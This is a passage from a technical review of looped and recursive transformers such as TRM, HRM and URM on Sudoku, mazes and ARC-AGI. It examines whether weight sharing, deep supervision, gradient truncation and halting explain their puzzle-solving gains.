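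They also show how a loop can imitate a chain of thought. A looped transformer can replace one that writes m intermediate words, feeding each back in. The looped one needs slightly more layers, somewhat longer vectors and m extra positions, and it takes m rounds. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a chain of polynomial length is enough for any problem solvable in polynomial time, which includes Horn clauses. Loops can probably solve the same problems, given enough rounds and space.

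### What shared weights cannot store

A network with N weights of b bits each has 2^(bN) possible weight settings. With the design and the number of repeats fixed, each setting computes one function, so the network can compute at most 2^(bN) different functions. Running the block 4,200 times instead of 42 does not raise this limit.

At 32 bits per weight, two shared layers of TRM's width hold about 200 million bits, and 42 distinct layers hold about 4.2 billion. A task with a billion yes-or-no questions whose answers follow no pattern has 2^1,000,000,000 possible answer lists. The shared network has too few bits to represent them all, however long it runs, but the distinct layers have enough that they may be able to. Sharing layers must therefore reduce accuracy on a task like this.

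Sudoku is close to the opposite case. A conventional solver needs only a short program, applied repeatedly, so the count does not rule out a network with a few million weights. ARC-AGI falls in between, because every task has its own rule. The count is only an upper limit, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A network with more than enough bits may still be unable to represent the right procedure.

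A theorem by Xu and Sato, which Le and colleagues summarise, is consistent with this. It shows that a block of fixed size can approximate any continuous function, within a broad class, as closely as desired if it repeats often enough. But closer approximations need weights with more bits, so b grows even though N does not. With 81 positions and one number at each, halving the spacing that controls the error also multiplies the required repeats by roughly 2⁸³.

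### Why training may miss these solutions

Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers to decide which points are connected in random graphs of 20 points. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but when the graphs were two separate chains of ten points each, they got almost none entirely right. The networks had enough depth for these chains, because two layers can handle distances of up to nine steps, the longest distance in a ten-point chain. Adding layers and searching extensively over training settings did not help.

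The networks had learned a shortcut, which was to guess that points with many connections are connected to each other. Ye and colleagues traced this to the training data. When two points are further apart than the network can follow, the correct algorithm misses the connection but the shortcut may still predict it, so training strengthens the shortcut. After they removed graphs with distances above nine, the same kind of network learned to solve the chains. In smaller experiments, networks trained without the longest distances they could handle failed to extend the method to those distances. These networks had distinct layers, but a loop trained with too few repeats for its puzzles might well have the same problem.

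Merrill and Sabharwal's own experiments are more encouraging. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million cup-shuffling sequences. In the best runs, a network needed about 4.8 more layers to handle sequences twice as long, close to the theoretical rate of 4 for distinct layers. With depth fixed at six layers, doubling the width let a network handle only about seven more shuffles. Training can evidently find solutions of roughly the predicted depth. But these networks did not share weights either, and they trained on far more examples than the 1,000 puzzles TRM learns from.

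Proofs that training succeeds cover only narrow cases. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer without a loop can learn to search a graph, given specially designed training examples. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026) shows that training a looped model can find the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to find the matrix's main direction. The proof assumes a simplified linear attention and starting weights so symmetrical that training reduces to adjusting two numbers. No comparable guarantee covers TRM, whose training cuts off most of the gradient and updates millions of weights. Even on mazes, where a fast method exists, the theorems don't show that training favors it, and some trained models learn a serial method instead.

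## Do repeated layers match the same number of distinct layers on puzzles?

Only experiments can show whether training finds shared weights that solve real puzzles. On addition, one layer repeated twelve times came within half a point of twelve distinct layers. Puzzles are a harder test because a solver may have to try possibilities as well as follow a fixed procedure, and because TRM and HRM usually learn from only 1,000 examples. Few studies of puzzle solvers compare shared and distinct layers at the same effective depth, and most of those that do also change something else.

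### Thirty layer applications on Sudoku

A masked diffusion model fills in a puzzle over several rounds, called denoising steps. In each step it predicts every empty cell, writes in the digits it is most confident about and leaves the rest for later. Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models*, gave such a model a block of six layers and ran the block five times within every denoising step. They compared it with 30 distinct layers that run once per step, and with the six layers run only once. Their collection of 9×9 Sudokus has 1.8 million boards. The models solved these shares of the test puzzles:

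| Layers in each denoising step | Parameters | 5 denoising steps | 40 denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 distinct, applied once | 10.8 million | 65.2% | 95.8% |
| 6 distinct, applied five times | 10.8 million | 93.6% | 98.0% |
| 30 distinct, applied once | 53.1 million | 77.8% | 97.2% |

The two networks with 30 layer applications do the same amount of arithmetic per step and had the same number of weight updates in training. With five denoising steps, the looped network leads by 15.8 percentage points with about a fifth of the parameters. With 40 steps, it leads by only 0.8 points. All scores in the table and on the other main tasks are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test puzzles. If so, the 15.8-point lead is 79 puzzles, too many to be chance, while the 0.8-point lead is four puzzles and could easily be chance.

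Solving a puzzle in five steps is hard because the network must fill many cells at once, including some that a person would reach only late in the puzzle. Each of these Sudokus has a single solution, so filling many cells at once does no harm if every prediction is right. Better predictions therefore help most when there are few steps. Carballo-Castro and colleagues measured the predictions directly on a separate group of boards whose solutions they had listed in full. Going from one loop to five cut the error in the predicted probabilities by a factor of 6 to 43, and further loops helped little.

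The two networks were trained differently, though. The looped network predicts the empty cells after every loop, and training averages the errors of all five predictions. The 30-layer network predicts only from its last layer. Some of the 15.8 points may therefore come from the extra feedback rather than the shared weights. A fairer comparison would have given the 30-layer network the same feedback by training it to predict after every sixth layer. The looped network also receives a learned vector that marks which loop it is in, so its five passes are not quite identical.

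The 30-layer network also repeats its layers, because it runs the whole stack with the same weights at each denoising step. At 40 steps, that makes 1,200 layer applications from 30 distinct layers, which may be why the gap almost disappears. Even the six layers without inner loops reach 95.8% at 40 steps (240 layer applications), far better than the 30 distinct layers at five steps (150 applications). So the experiment compares two ways of arranging repetition, and sharing layers within a step looks better when there are few steps.

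On Countdown, where the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target, the looped networks have a smaller lead. With four numbers and 20 denoising steps, three layers looped five times solve 70.2% of problems, compared with 69.4% for 15 distinct layers. Looped ten times, they solve 74.4%, compared with 69.6% for 30 distinct layers. If these tests also had 500 problems, even the larger gap is less than two standard errors. Still, doubling the number of distinct layers barely helps, and the looped network does no worse with a fifth to a tenth of the parameters.

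The gains are much larger at equal parameter counts, though ten loops then take ten times the computation. On Countdown with five numbers and 30 steps, the score rises from 15.6% to 56.4%.

### Separate weights inside TRM

In *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models*, Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues (2026) built an untied version of TRM, in which each of the seven network applications in a cycle has its own weights. They were studying quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, and needed a TRM with less reuse to test whether rounding errors build up when the same rounded weights run hundreds of times. Before any rounding, the untied version solved 69.8% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary TRM.

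The untied version still shares weights across its three cycles and 16 supervision steps, so each weight is used 48 times per puzzle, compared with 336 times in the ordinary TRM. The experiment therefore compares a loop of 14 distinct layers with a loop of two, both with 672 layer applications. Ingolfsson and colleagues call it a "matched-capacity" control and say that they left the rest of the architecture and the training unchanged. However, seven copies of the network at the same width hold about seven times as many weights, so the two versions match in depth, computation and training procedure but apparently not in number of parameters.

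With about 423,000 test puzzles, the choice of puzzles can't explain a gap of 14.3 points. Chance variation between training runs still could, because the untied model's score comes from a single run. Glass and colleagues' two runs of the ordinary TRM differed by about as much, scoring 70.0% and 84.6%, even though the weights were arranged the same way in both.

In this study, sharing weights also made the model more sensitive to rounding. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the ordinary TRM's score by 5.6 points and the untied one's by only 0.9, since an error in a shared weight has an effect every time the weight is used. The ordinary TRM still scored higher, 78.5% to 68.9%.

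Jolicoeur-Martineau untied less of the network, and accuracy also fell, but by less. Giving the updates of y their own network lowered accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme by 5 points. This is the cleanest of the tests because it changed only the number of weights. Another test doubled the block from two layers to four and halved the updates of z in each cycle from six to three. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.5%, even though effective depth per supervision step rose slightly, from 42 to 48. This test changed more than weight sharing, because the network also revised z nine times per supervision step instead of 18, and the clues entered the calculation half as often.

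Whether these losses could be chance depends on how much TRM varies from run to run. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, three runs of TRM averaged 83.6% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which would make a loss of 5 or 8 points hard to explain by chance. But Glass and colleagues' two runs differed enough that both losses could be chance. The three separate tests point the same way, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

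Results on other data are more mixed. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared one shared module with separate modules for the two states, this time at equal parameter counts. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by a fixed rule. The two were nearly equal on an arithmetic task. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their Sudoku models on the full set of several million puzzles, without reshuffled copies, whereas Jolicoeur-Martineau trained on 1,000.

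In Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests, TRM did best with 42 layer applications per supervision step. It solved only 63.2% of the puzzles with 7 applications and 73.7% with 12, and HRM solved 46.4% with 9. The early rise is far too large to be noise. With more than 42 applications, TRM did slightly worse, and HRM's score also eventually fell. A real fall would suggest that repeating a block doesn't simply add useful depth, but this one is only a few points, and given the variation between runs, it's safer to say that the gains stop than that extra repeats hurt.

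### Between full sharing and none

These studies each compare a few arrangements of the weights. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests six, ranging from one set of weights shared by all 12 layers to a separate set for each layer. Every network applies 12 layers, which use 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 sets of weights in rotation. The networks read a list of shuffles and must give the combined result after each one. One version of the task uses the 24 possible shuffles of four cups, and a harder version uses the 60 even shuffles of five cups.

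They built the series twice. In one, all networks have vectors of the same length, so the number of parameters grows about tenfold from one end to the other. In the other, the vectors get shorter as sets are added, which keeps the number of parameters constant. After training on lists of up to 32 shuffles, the networks got these percentages of positions right on lists of 64, averaged over three runs:

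| Sets of weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cups, equal width | 21 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 26 |
| Four cups, equal parameters | 21 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Five cups, equal width | 10 | 23 | 17 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| Five cups, equal parameters | 10 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues read the last row as showing that networks can't learn the harder task without weight reuse, which they call "a load-bearing inductive bias" (a built-in preference for some solutions over others). But in the row above it, where width is equal, the network with full sharing has the lowest score of all. Wider networks without sharing outscore it, so lack of sharing can't be what makes the task impossible to learn.

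The narrow vectors are a more likely cause. A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, so 12 sets of weights can have the same total number of parameters as one only if the vectors are about three and a half times shorter. Such a network may be too narrow to learn the 3,600 ways in which two of the 60 shuffles can combine. Other results in the same study support this. When Zhang and colleagues used all 120 shuffles of five cups, their small networks never learned to combine even two of them, while networks twice as wide did. The narrower layers also do less arithmetic, about a twelfth as much with 12 sets, so the rows with equal parameters don't have equal computation.

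All of these networks do badly on lists of 64. A network that got the first two positions right and guessed the rest would score about 5% on five cups, so one that scores 5% has learned next to nothing. The 10% for full sharing is equivalent to about five correct positions out of 64, and the 21% on four cups to about eleven. Part of the reason may be that fully shared networks tend to work through the list a few positions per loop, so 12 layer applications are too few to reach the end.

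Three runs are also very few for the five-cup task. When Zhang and colleagues trained fully shared networks with one loop per shuffle, only 8 of 22 runs learned to chain the shuffles and continue beyond the training length, so an average of three such runs depends mostly on how many happened to succeed.

In all four rows, a network with two to six sets of weights scores best. The differences are too small to show which number is best, but they are a reason to consider partial sharing as well as full sharing and none. At equal width, where computation is also equal, full sharing scores worst on both tasks. Ingolfsson and colleagues and Jolicoeur-Martineau found the opposite on Sudoku.

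### Networks that run only once

The starkest contrast in the HRM paper is with a single-pass transformer of the same size, which solved no Sudokus and no mazes after training on 1,000 examples of each. It is tempting to conclude that networks of this kind fail at any capacity. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their own single-pass control alongside several recursive networks, with the following exact accuracies:

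| Task | Single pass | HRM | TRM | Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3% | 50.0% | 87.4% | 98.4% |
| Maze | 8.0% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 84.7% |
| Arithmetic, results up to 101 | 78.5% | 92.0% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| Arithmetic, results of 102 to 201 | 7.5% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 71.2% |
| Game of Life | 8.2% | 5.0% | 7.1% | 66.1% |

In the arithmetic task, the network receives three to eight numbers and the result of a calculation, and must find which operations connect them. With eight numbers there are 4⁷, or 16,384, possible answers. Training used only results up to 101.

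The Sudoku score is consistent with the zero in the HRM paper. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their control, which also has eight layers, on the full set of puzzles, and Wang and colleagues got a similar 16.9% when they used the full set. A single-pass network can evidently learn to solve some of these Sudokus, probably the easier ones, but not from 1,000 examples.

The maze results are more informative, because both groups used the same 1,000 training mazes, but one control scored 0% and the other 8.0%. The training recipe must account for that difference. Even at 8.0%, single-pass networks are far behind on mazes, but a score of zero evidently depends partly on how much effort went into training the control.

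Recursive networks don't always beat single-pass ones, either. In the Game of Life task, the network receives a starting grid and a number of steps, and must return the grid after applying the rule that many times. HRM and TRM score slightly below the single-pass network, even though the task seems well suited to a loop. URM, a relative of TRM that also mixes nearby positions directly, reaches 55.4%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own model, which limits how far each update can move the state, does better still. A loop is not enough if training fails to find the right rule to repeat.

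It isn't certain that the networks in the recursive columns trained on the same Sudokus as the others in the table. Shakhvalieva and colleagues say they retrained HRM and TRM, but TRM's 87.4% on Sudoku is identical to the score Jolicoeur-Martineau published for training on 1,000 puzzles. Two of Shakhvalieva and colleagues' ARC-AGI-1 scores also match published ones to the decimal.

Most importantly, none of these experiments compares shared with distinct layers at equal depth. The single-pass network applies eight layers. TRM applies 672 over its 16 supervision steps, which is 84 times as much computation, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model uses 96 times as much. They describe the single-pass network as a control for recurrence, not an equal-compute baseline. This comparison can show that eight layers are too few, but not that distinct layers fail at any capacity, which would be more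 surprising.

Testing that claim requires adding distinct layers, which Wang and colleagues did on the full Sudoku set. Their transformer improved when they made it deeper but not when they made it wider. The gains levelled off well below HRM, which solved nearly all the puzzles. This is good evidence that Sudoku requires depth rather than width, but weaker evidence for sharing layers, because HRM also has two modules and, unlike a network that answers only once, receives feedback after every supervision step.

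The levelling off may also be a failure of training. The error signal has to pass back through every layer of a deep stack, and it tends to fade on the way. Wang and colleagues found that in a deep network with distinct layers, the state changed substantially mainly in the first and last layers. If the middle layers did almost nothing, the network's useful depth was less than its layer count, and a better training method might recover some of the difference.

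Wang and colleagues also cite an ordinary transformer with 175 million parameters, trained on a million examples. It solved fewer than 20% of 30×30 mazes, even when one correct answer in 64 attempts counted as success. Size and data alone are evidently not enough for every design.

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* also tests models on N-Queens, where the solver completes an arrangement of queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On an 8×8 board, a single-pass transformer with 8 layers solved 40.4% of puzzles and one with 32 layers solved 40.2%, despite having almost four times as many parameters. A plain looped transformer with 7 million parameters solved 68.1%. On a 10×10 board, the 8-layer and 32-layer transformers solved 13.6% and 13.1%, the looped transformer solved 50.0%, and TRM solved only 17.5%.

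But many of these boards have several valid solutions, and a network that fills in the whole board at once can mix them. A transformer with distinct layers and 10.6 million parameters that wrote its answer one symbol at a time solved 96.3% of the 8×8 boards, well ahead of every recursive network that followed a single fixed path. It also runs its layers many times, once for each symbol, and can use what it has already written. The single-pass networks' failure here therefore has much to do with having to give the whole answer at once.

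Eight distinct layers fail on hard puzzles, and 32 do no better on N-Queens. On Sudoku, more distinct layers help up to a point. No group has shown that a well-trained network with hundreds of distinct layers would fail, so these experiments do not establish the claim that single-pass models fail regardless of capacity.

### Overfitting or one reusable rule

Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion beats larger networks because it reduces overfitting, but says no theory backs this up. A network overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. When it trains on only 1,000 Sudokus, extra weights give it more ways to overfit.

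Several results fit this explanation. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried a mixture of experts, which has several feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each vector. This added weights without adding depth, and accuracy on new puzzles fell sharply. Glass and colleagues' one-state TRM also memorised its training puzzles, even though its weights were already shared.

Extra weights also seem to hurt less with more training puzzles. When TRM was trained on 1,000 Sudokus, going from two to four layers lowered its score by about 8 points. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' four-layer model reached 98.4% after training on the full set. Enlarging the block to eight layers gave no consistent gain across their tasks, but they reported no collapse. Using separate modules instead of shared ones lowered TRM's score by 5 points but worked slightly better on Sudoku in their experiments. The designs differ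 in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Another possibility is that sharing steers the network towards a single reusable rule. A shared block can't learn different operations for the third and ninth layers unless the state contains something that distinguishes them. Sharing also means that each layer is trained on more uses per weight update. In TRM, gradients run through 14 layer applications at each update, so each of the two shared layers receives gradients from seven uses, while each of the 14 layers in Ingolfsson and colleagues' untied version receives them from only one.

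The two explanations overlap, because a preference for one reusable rule also discourages memorising puzzles. But when examples are plentiful, overfitting should matter much less, while a preference for the right kind of rule might still help, particularly on inputs longer than those in training.

The evidence from larger training sets is mixed. With 1.8 million boards, the looped diffusion model won clearly at five denoising steps, and a shortage of puzzles is unlikely to explain that result. But the model also had feedback after every loop, which may explain some or all of its lead. Zhang and colleagues' networks trained on millions of shuffle lists and were tested on longer ones, which should have favoured a reusable rule, but at equal width full sharing came last. On addition, distinct layers were ahead by a fraction of a point.

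Another possible explanation is that deep stacks of distinct layers are harder to train. Looping could then help by making good weights easier to find, whatever the number of examples. This would fit both the idle middle layers that Wang and colleagues found and the diffusion result, where each loop got its own feedback.

Overfitting is the best-supported explanation of why fewer weights do better on the benchmarks with 1,000 puzzles, but it doesn't explain why looping works at all. In *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, a plain looped transformer without TRM's feedback after each supervision step averaged 61.7% on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark on which Wang and colleagues' single-pass network had scored zero. Much of that difference must come from the extra depth, which distinct layers could also provide in principle.

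None of these studies ran the experiment needed to distinguish between the explanations. It would train a TRM with 42 distinct layers per supervision step in the usual way, several times on 1,000 puzzles and several times on the full set. Accuracy on the training puzzles would be the most informative result, because a network that has overfitted solves those puzzles but fails on new ones. If the network couldn't solve even its training puzzles, the problem would be something other than overfitting.

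## How much of the gain comes from the training procedure?

HRM and TRM have an unusual training method as well as an unusual architecture. In this method, called deep supervision, the model receives feedback and a weight update after every supervision step. A high score for the whole system doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the repeated layers and how much from the training method.

### Taking HRM apart

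*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025) is an early study of this question by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks. Its researchers changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the effect on ARC-AGI-1. They first replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, about 27 million parameters, and kept the rest of the training pipeline the same. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. Running HRM's modules more or fewer times than usual lowered its score.

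The replacement transformer was also a looped network. It still ran inside what ARC Prize calls the outer loop, the sequence of supervision steps, and applied the same weights up to 16 times to a state that it carried forward. The experiment therefore shows only that HRM's two modules add little to such a loop, not that HRM does little better than a network without recursion. Even the 5 points may partly reflect extra computation. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that the two networks had equal numbers of parameters but HRM did more calculation.

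The outer loop had a much larger effect. Going from one loop to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports scores of 19% with a single supervision step and 39% with deep supervision.

ARC Prize then varied the number of loops at test time separately from the number in training. A network trained with up to 16 loops but run with only one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one loop. If one loop in both training and testing gives 19% and 16 loops in both give 39%, then at least three quarters of the gain remains when the network runs only one loop at test time.

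This is some evidence against the idea that the network reasons its way to an answer over those 16 steps, since stopping after the first step should then lose most of the benefit. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a trained TRM, which solved 38.25% of 400 tasks after its first recursion step and 40.5% at the end, a difference of nine tasks. Repetition may therefore matter more for learning to produce a good first answer than for improving that answer later.

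The training target helps explain this, since every supervision step, including the first, is trained to produce the complete solution. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) compares HRM to a consistency model, a type of image generator that learns to turn a partly noisy image directly into the finished picture. HRM likewise learns to go directly from whatever state it has reached to the final answer. Because all the steps share weights, training the later steps probably improves the first one too.

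However, a single supervision step still involves recursion, because it applies 24 layers in HRM and 30 or 42 in TRM. Later steps may also matter more on other puzzles. On Sudoku, Ge and colleagues got the best results by running HRM for the maximum number of steps, although it solved some difficult puzzles in only a few steps.

### Building a Sudoku solver in stages

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, worked in the opposite direction. They started with an ordinary stack of layers and added the parts of TRM one by one, tuning the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for each version. Their results on Sudoku-Extreme were:

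| Network and training | Layer applications | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 42 distinct layers | 42 | 2.6% |
| 2 shared layers, repeated 21 times | 42 | 32.6% |
| Twice as many repeats | 84 | 51.3% |
| 16 times as many repeats, feedback only at the end | 672 | 51.8% |
| Feedback after each of 16 segments, one weight update at the end | 672 | 47.1% |
| Feedback and a weight update after each segment | 672 | 74.7% |
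| Two states, with gradients through only part of each segment | 672 | 75.4% |
| Learned halting during training | 672 | 84.8% |

The first two rows compare shared and distinct layers at equal effective depth. The stack of distinct layers had 105.6 million parameters and solved 93.8% of its training puzzles, so it failed on new ones because it overfitted, not because training broke down. The two shared layers fitted the training puzzles about equally well, at 94.5%, but solved twelve times as many new ones. Moderate sharing helped very little. 21 distinct layers run twice scored 3.3%, and six run seven times scored 4.8%. The looped network also receives the puzzle again at every repeat, which an ordinary stack does not, so sharing may not explain the whole improvement.

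With feedback only at the end, extra repeats helped only up to a point, and 16 times the original depth was barely better than twice the original depth. To fit the longer run into memory, Huang and colleagues had to cut off most of its gradient, which may have limited its performance.

Adding feedback along the way made the result slightly worse when the weights changed only at the end of the run. Updating the weights after each segment raised accuracy from 47.1% to 74.7%, with the same number of repeats and the same number of answers to learn from. Huang and colleagues attribute this to stale states. A single update at the end corrects all 16 states at once, including early ones that are still far from any solution, and by then the weights that produced those states are out of date. With immediate updates, each new segment runs on the corrected weights. Feedback on only the last five segments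 scored 57.5%, better than feedback on all 16, which supports this explanation. But the immediate schedule also makes 16 weight updates per run instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the extra updates alone.

Accuracy rises by 82.2 points from the first row to the last. Sharing weights at fixed depth adds 30.0 points, and extra repeats add 19.2. Changes to training account for almost all of the remaining 33.0, since the second state adds only 0.7. Adding the components in a different order would give different shares, but neither the architecture nor the training method produces a strong solver alone.

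Another comparison suggests an even larger effect of training. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) applied TRM's procedure to a network much like the one Palm and colleagues used for Sudoku in 2017, in which cells exchange messages. At about 32,000 parameters, the older design, trained the older way with gradients through every round, solved 13.2% of Sudoku-Extreme, while the newer version solved 98.7%. Training is not the only difference, because Salvatori and colleagues also added a separate answer state, and their procedure makes much longer runs practical.

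Mohamud and Ravanelli likewise write that deep supervision "seems to be a main driver of performance" for their randomly ordered version of TRM, on both Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1.

### How far back the gradient should reach

In the ARC Prize results, the recursion inside each supervision step seemed to add little. By Jolicoeur-Martineau's account, it raised the score only from 35.7% to 39.0%. TRM was partly a reply to this. HRM calculates gradients through only the last update of each module, so its earlier updates receive very little training signal. When TRM used the same short gradient, it solved 56.5% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, close to HRM's 55.0%. With gradients through all seven updates of the last cycle, it solved 87.4%.

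Both versions apply the same 42 layers per supervision step, so the 30.9-point gap comes from training alone. It is about twice the gap between Glass and colleagues' two runs of TRM, so chance is an unlikely explanation. ARC Prize may have found little benefit from the inner recursion because HRM's training hardly reached it, though the two results come from different puzzles.

A longer gradient isn't always better. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Reasoning Model*, tested a two-layer block that runs eight times per supervision step, and varied how many of the last loops had gradients. The scores on ARC-AGI-1 with one attempt were:

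| Loops with gradients | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 22.5 | 34.3 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |

One loop is clearly too few. The evidence that eight are too many is weaker, because eight loops score only 3.25 points below the best, or about 13 of 400 tasks. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* also reports that accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was lower when gradients ran through 1 or 16 denoising steps than when they ran through an intermediate number.

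Mathematically, leaving earlier repeats out of the gradient can do little harm or a lot. In the series behind HRM's one-step gradient, I + J + J² + …, each further term comes from one repeat earlier. If J is the number 0.5, the three latest repeats contribute 1.75 out of a total of 2, so leaving out the rest loses little. But if J is 1.2, the contribution from 20 repeats earlier is 38 times as large as the latest one, so leaving out earlier repeats can discard most of the gradient. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) points out that a shorter gradient also frees computation that could be used for more loops, so comparisons at a fixed number of loops can't show whether shortening it is worthwhile.

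Which updates receive gradients can matter as much as how many do. Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran four high-level cycles per supervision step, each with two low-level updates and one high-level update. On the task of finding missing arithmetic operations, they compared two settings that each passed gradients through six updates. The first setting covered every update in the last two cycles. The second covered the last three cycles but skipped the first low-level update in each. On results larger than any in training, the first setting scored 71.2% and the second 17.9%. The second scored 99.6% on results within the training range, so testing only within that range would not have revealed the difference. Each setting had only one run, and networks can differ widely from run to run in whether they learn a rule that extends to new cases, but the gap is still very large for two networks that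 do the same forward calculation.

The best gradient length also depends on how far information has to travel. Salvatori and colleagues found that short gradients work well when cells that constrain each other are directly connected. When messages must first pass through intermediate nodes, such as one for each row, the network needs gradients through more updates. Le and colleagues note that if the puzzle enters the loop only at the start, cutting the gradient partway through also stops the layers that encode the puzzle from learning through the loop. HRM and TRM avoid this by adding the encoded puzzle, x, at every low-level update.

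### Averaging, halting and stability

TRM is tested with a running average of its weights instead of the latest weights. After each update, the average keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the new weights, so it mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates. Without this averaging, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme falls from 87.4% to 79.9%. Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced the averaging because HRM tended to overfit small training sets quickly and then diverge. Glass and colleagues saw differences this large between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

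Halting saves time, but it also changes what the network learns. When Huang and colleagues stopped training on puzzles once the halting head classified them as solved, accuracy on new puzzles rose from 75.4% to 84.8%. Accuracy on the training puzzles fell from 99.3% to 82.2%, as the network spent less time on easy puzzles it could already solve. Jolicoeur-Martineau also found that accuracy dropped significantly without early stopping.

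The choice of stopping rule matters, though. When Huang and colleagues removed each puzzle once its grid matched the true solution, instead of relying on the network's own estimate, accuracy fell to 13.6%. Perhaps removing a puzzle the first time its grid is correct gives the network no practice in keeping a correct answer, but this is a guess. Halting had a much smaller effect on ARC-AGI-1, where ARC Prize found that it improved on a fixed 16 loops by only a few points.

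HRM's halting method runs the network a second time for every weight update to estimate whether continuing would help. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed that extra run, and accuracy went from 86.1% to 87.4%, which is not a meaningful change. At test time, halting reduces computation but does not improve the answers. In Huang and colleagues' final model, it cut the average number of steps on a smaller Sudoku test from 16 to 5.4, while accuracy went from 84.3% to 84.0%.

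Batch size can also matter a lot. When a batch is too large for memory, developers often use gradient accumulation, which processes the batch in parts and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared this with processing all 8,192 examples together on the Game of Life. Accuracy on cases outside the training distribution was 63.2% with the full batch and 37.7% with four parts, and the average gradient was about 170 times as large with the parts. In an ordinary network, the two methods should give nearly the same update, so something besides adding the gradients in parts must have changed. The cause may be how the states carried between supervision steps were handled. For example, if one update combined several steps on the same puzzles, training would resemble the delayed schedule that did poorly on Sudoku.

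To make the loop more stable, Shakhvalieva and colleagues limited the change in each low-level update to 70% of the state's length and let a learned gate decide how much of that change to apply. They also clipped large gradients, added a little noise and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, with the same parts off at every repeat. Over three runs each, adding the gate, clipping, dropout and noise had these effects (average ± standard deviation):

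| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Game of Life, familiar range | 61.95% ± 3.32 | 66.08% ± 0.11 |
| Sudoku, full training set | 97.29% ± 1.06 | 98.41% ± 0.21 |

The main benefit of these additions is that results vary less between runs, though three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Before they were added, the newer model already scored about 62% on the Game of Life, compared with 7.1% for TRM, so most of that gap must come from something else. Batch size is a good candidate, since TRM trained with batches of 768 and the newer model with batches of 8,192.

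Some changes to training mainly affect speed. *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) varied TRM's recursion depth during training, which cut training time from 10.6 hours to 4.7. Sudoku accuracy was almost unchanged, at 85.5% compared with 85.1% for the baseline. Weighting supervision steps differently in the training error also saved time, but lowered accuracy to 78.6%.

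### Does the hierarchy matter?

Wang and colleagues attributed HRM's computational depth to its hierarchy and two speeds. Ge and colleagues tested this on Sudoku by removing the high-level module and expanding the low-level one from four layers to eight. The simpler model matched or slightly outperformed HRM, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes, compared with 4 hours 21 minutes for HRM. It applies 8 layers per supervision step to HRM's 24, which helps explain the shorter time. Together with ARC Prize's transformer, this result makes it unlikely that HRM's scores depend on its hierarchy.

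Separate modules don't consistently help or hurt. In the equal-parameter tests that Shakhvalieva and colleagues ran, the better arrangement changed from task to task. Two states that update at different speeds are another matter, since they can share one set of weights, as they do in TRM. For Huang and colleagues, the value of the second state depended on the gradient:

| Gradients within a segment | One state | Two states |
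|---|---|---|
| Through all 21 updates | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Through the last 7 updates | 67.2% | 75.4% |

Two states score 4.9 points lower than one state with the longer gradient, but 8.2 points higher with the shorter one. Someone who tested only one gradient length would draw the wrong general conclusion. This may be why studies disagree about whether TRM needs its second state.

Neri and colleagues gave HRM and TRM a third state, which changes at an intermediate speed, and gave URM, which normally has one state, a second, slower one. The extra state brought no consistent advantage. But they trained on a single GPU with far less computation than the original projects, and all of their models solved almost no tasks, so the result is weak evidence on whether more states could help.

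### What URM changed

Gao and colleagues developed the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) because they thought earlier work had focused too much on elaborate designs and too little on recurrence. URM has one state and a four-layer block that runs eight times per supervision step, with gradients passing through the last six runs. Its main new part is a short convolution, inside the feed-forward network, that mixes values from neighbouring positions.

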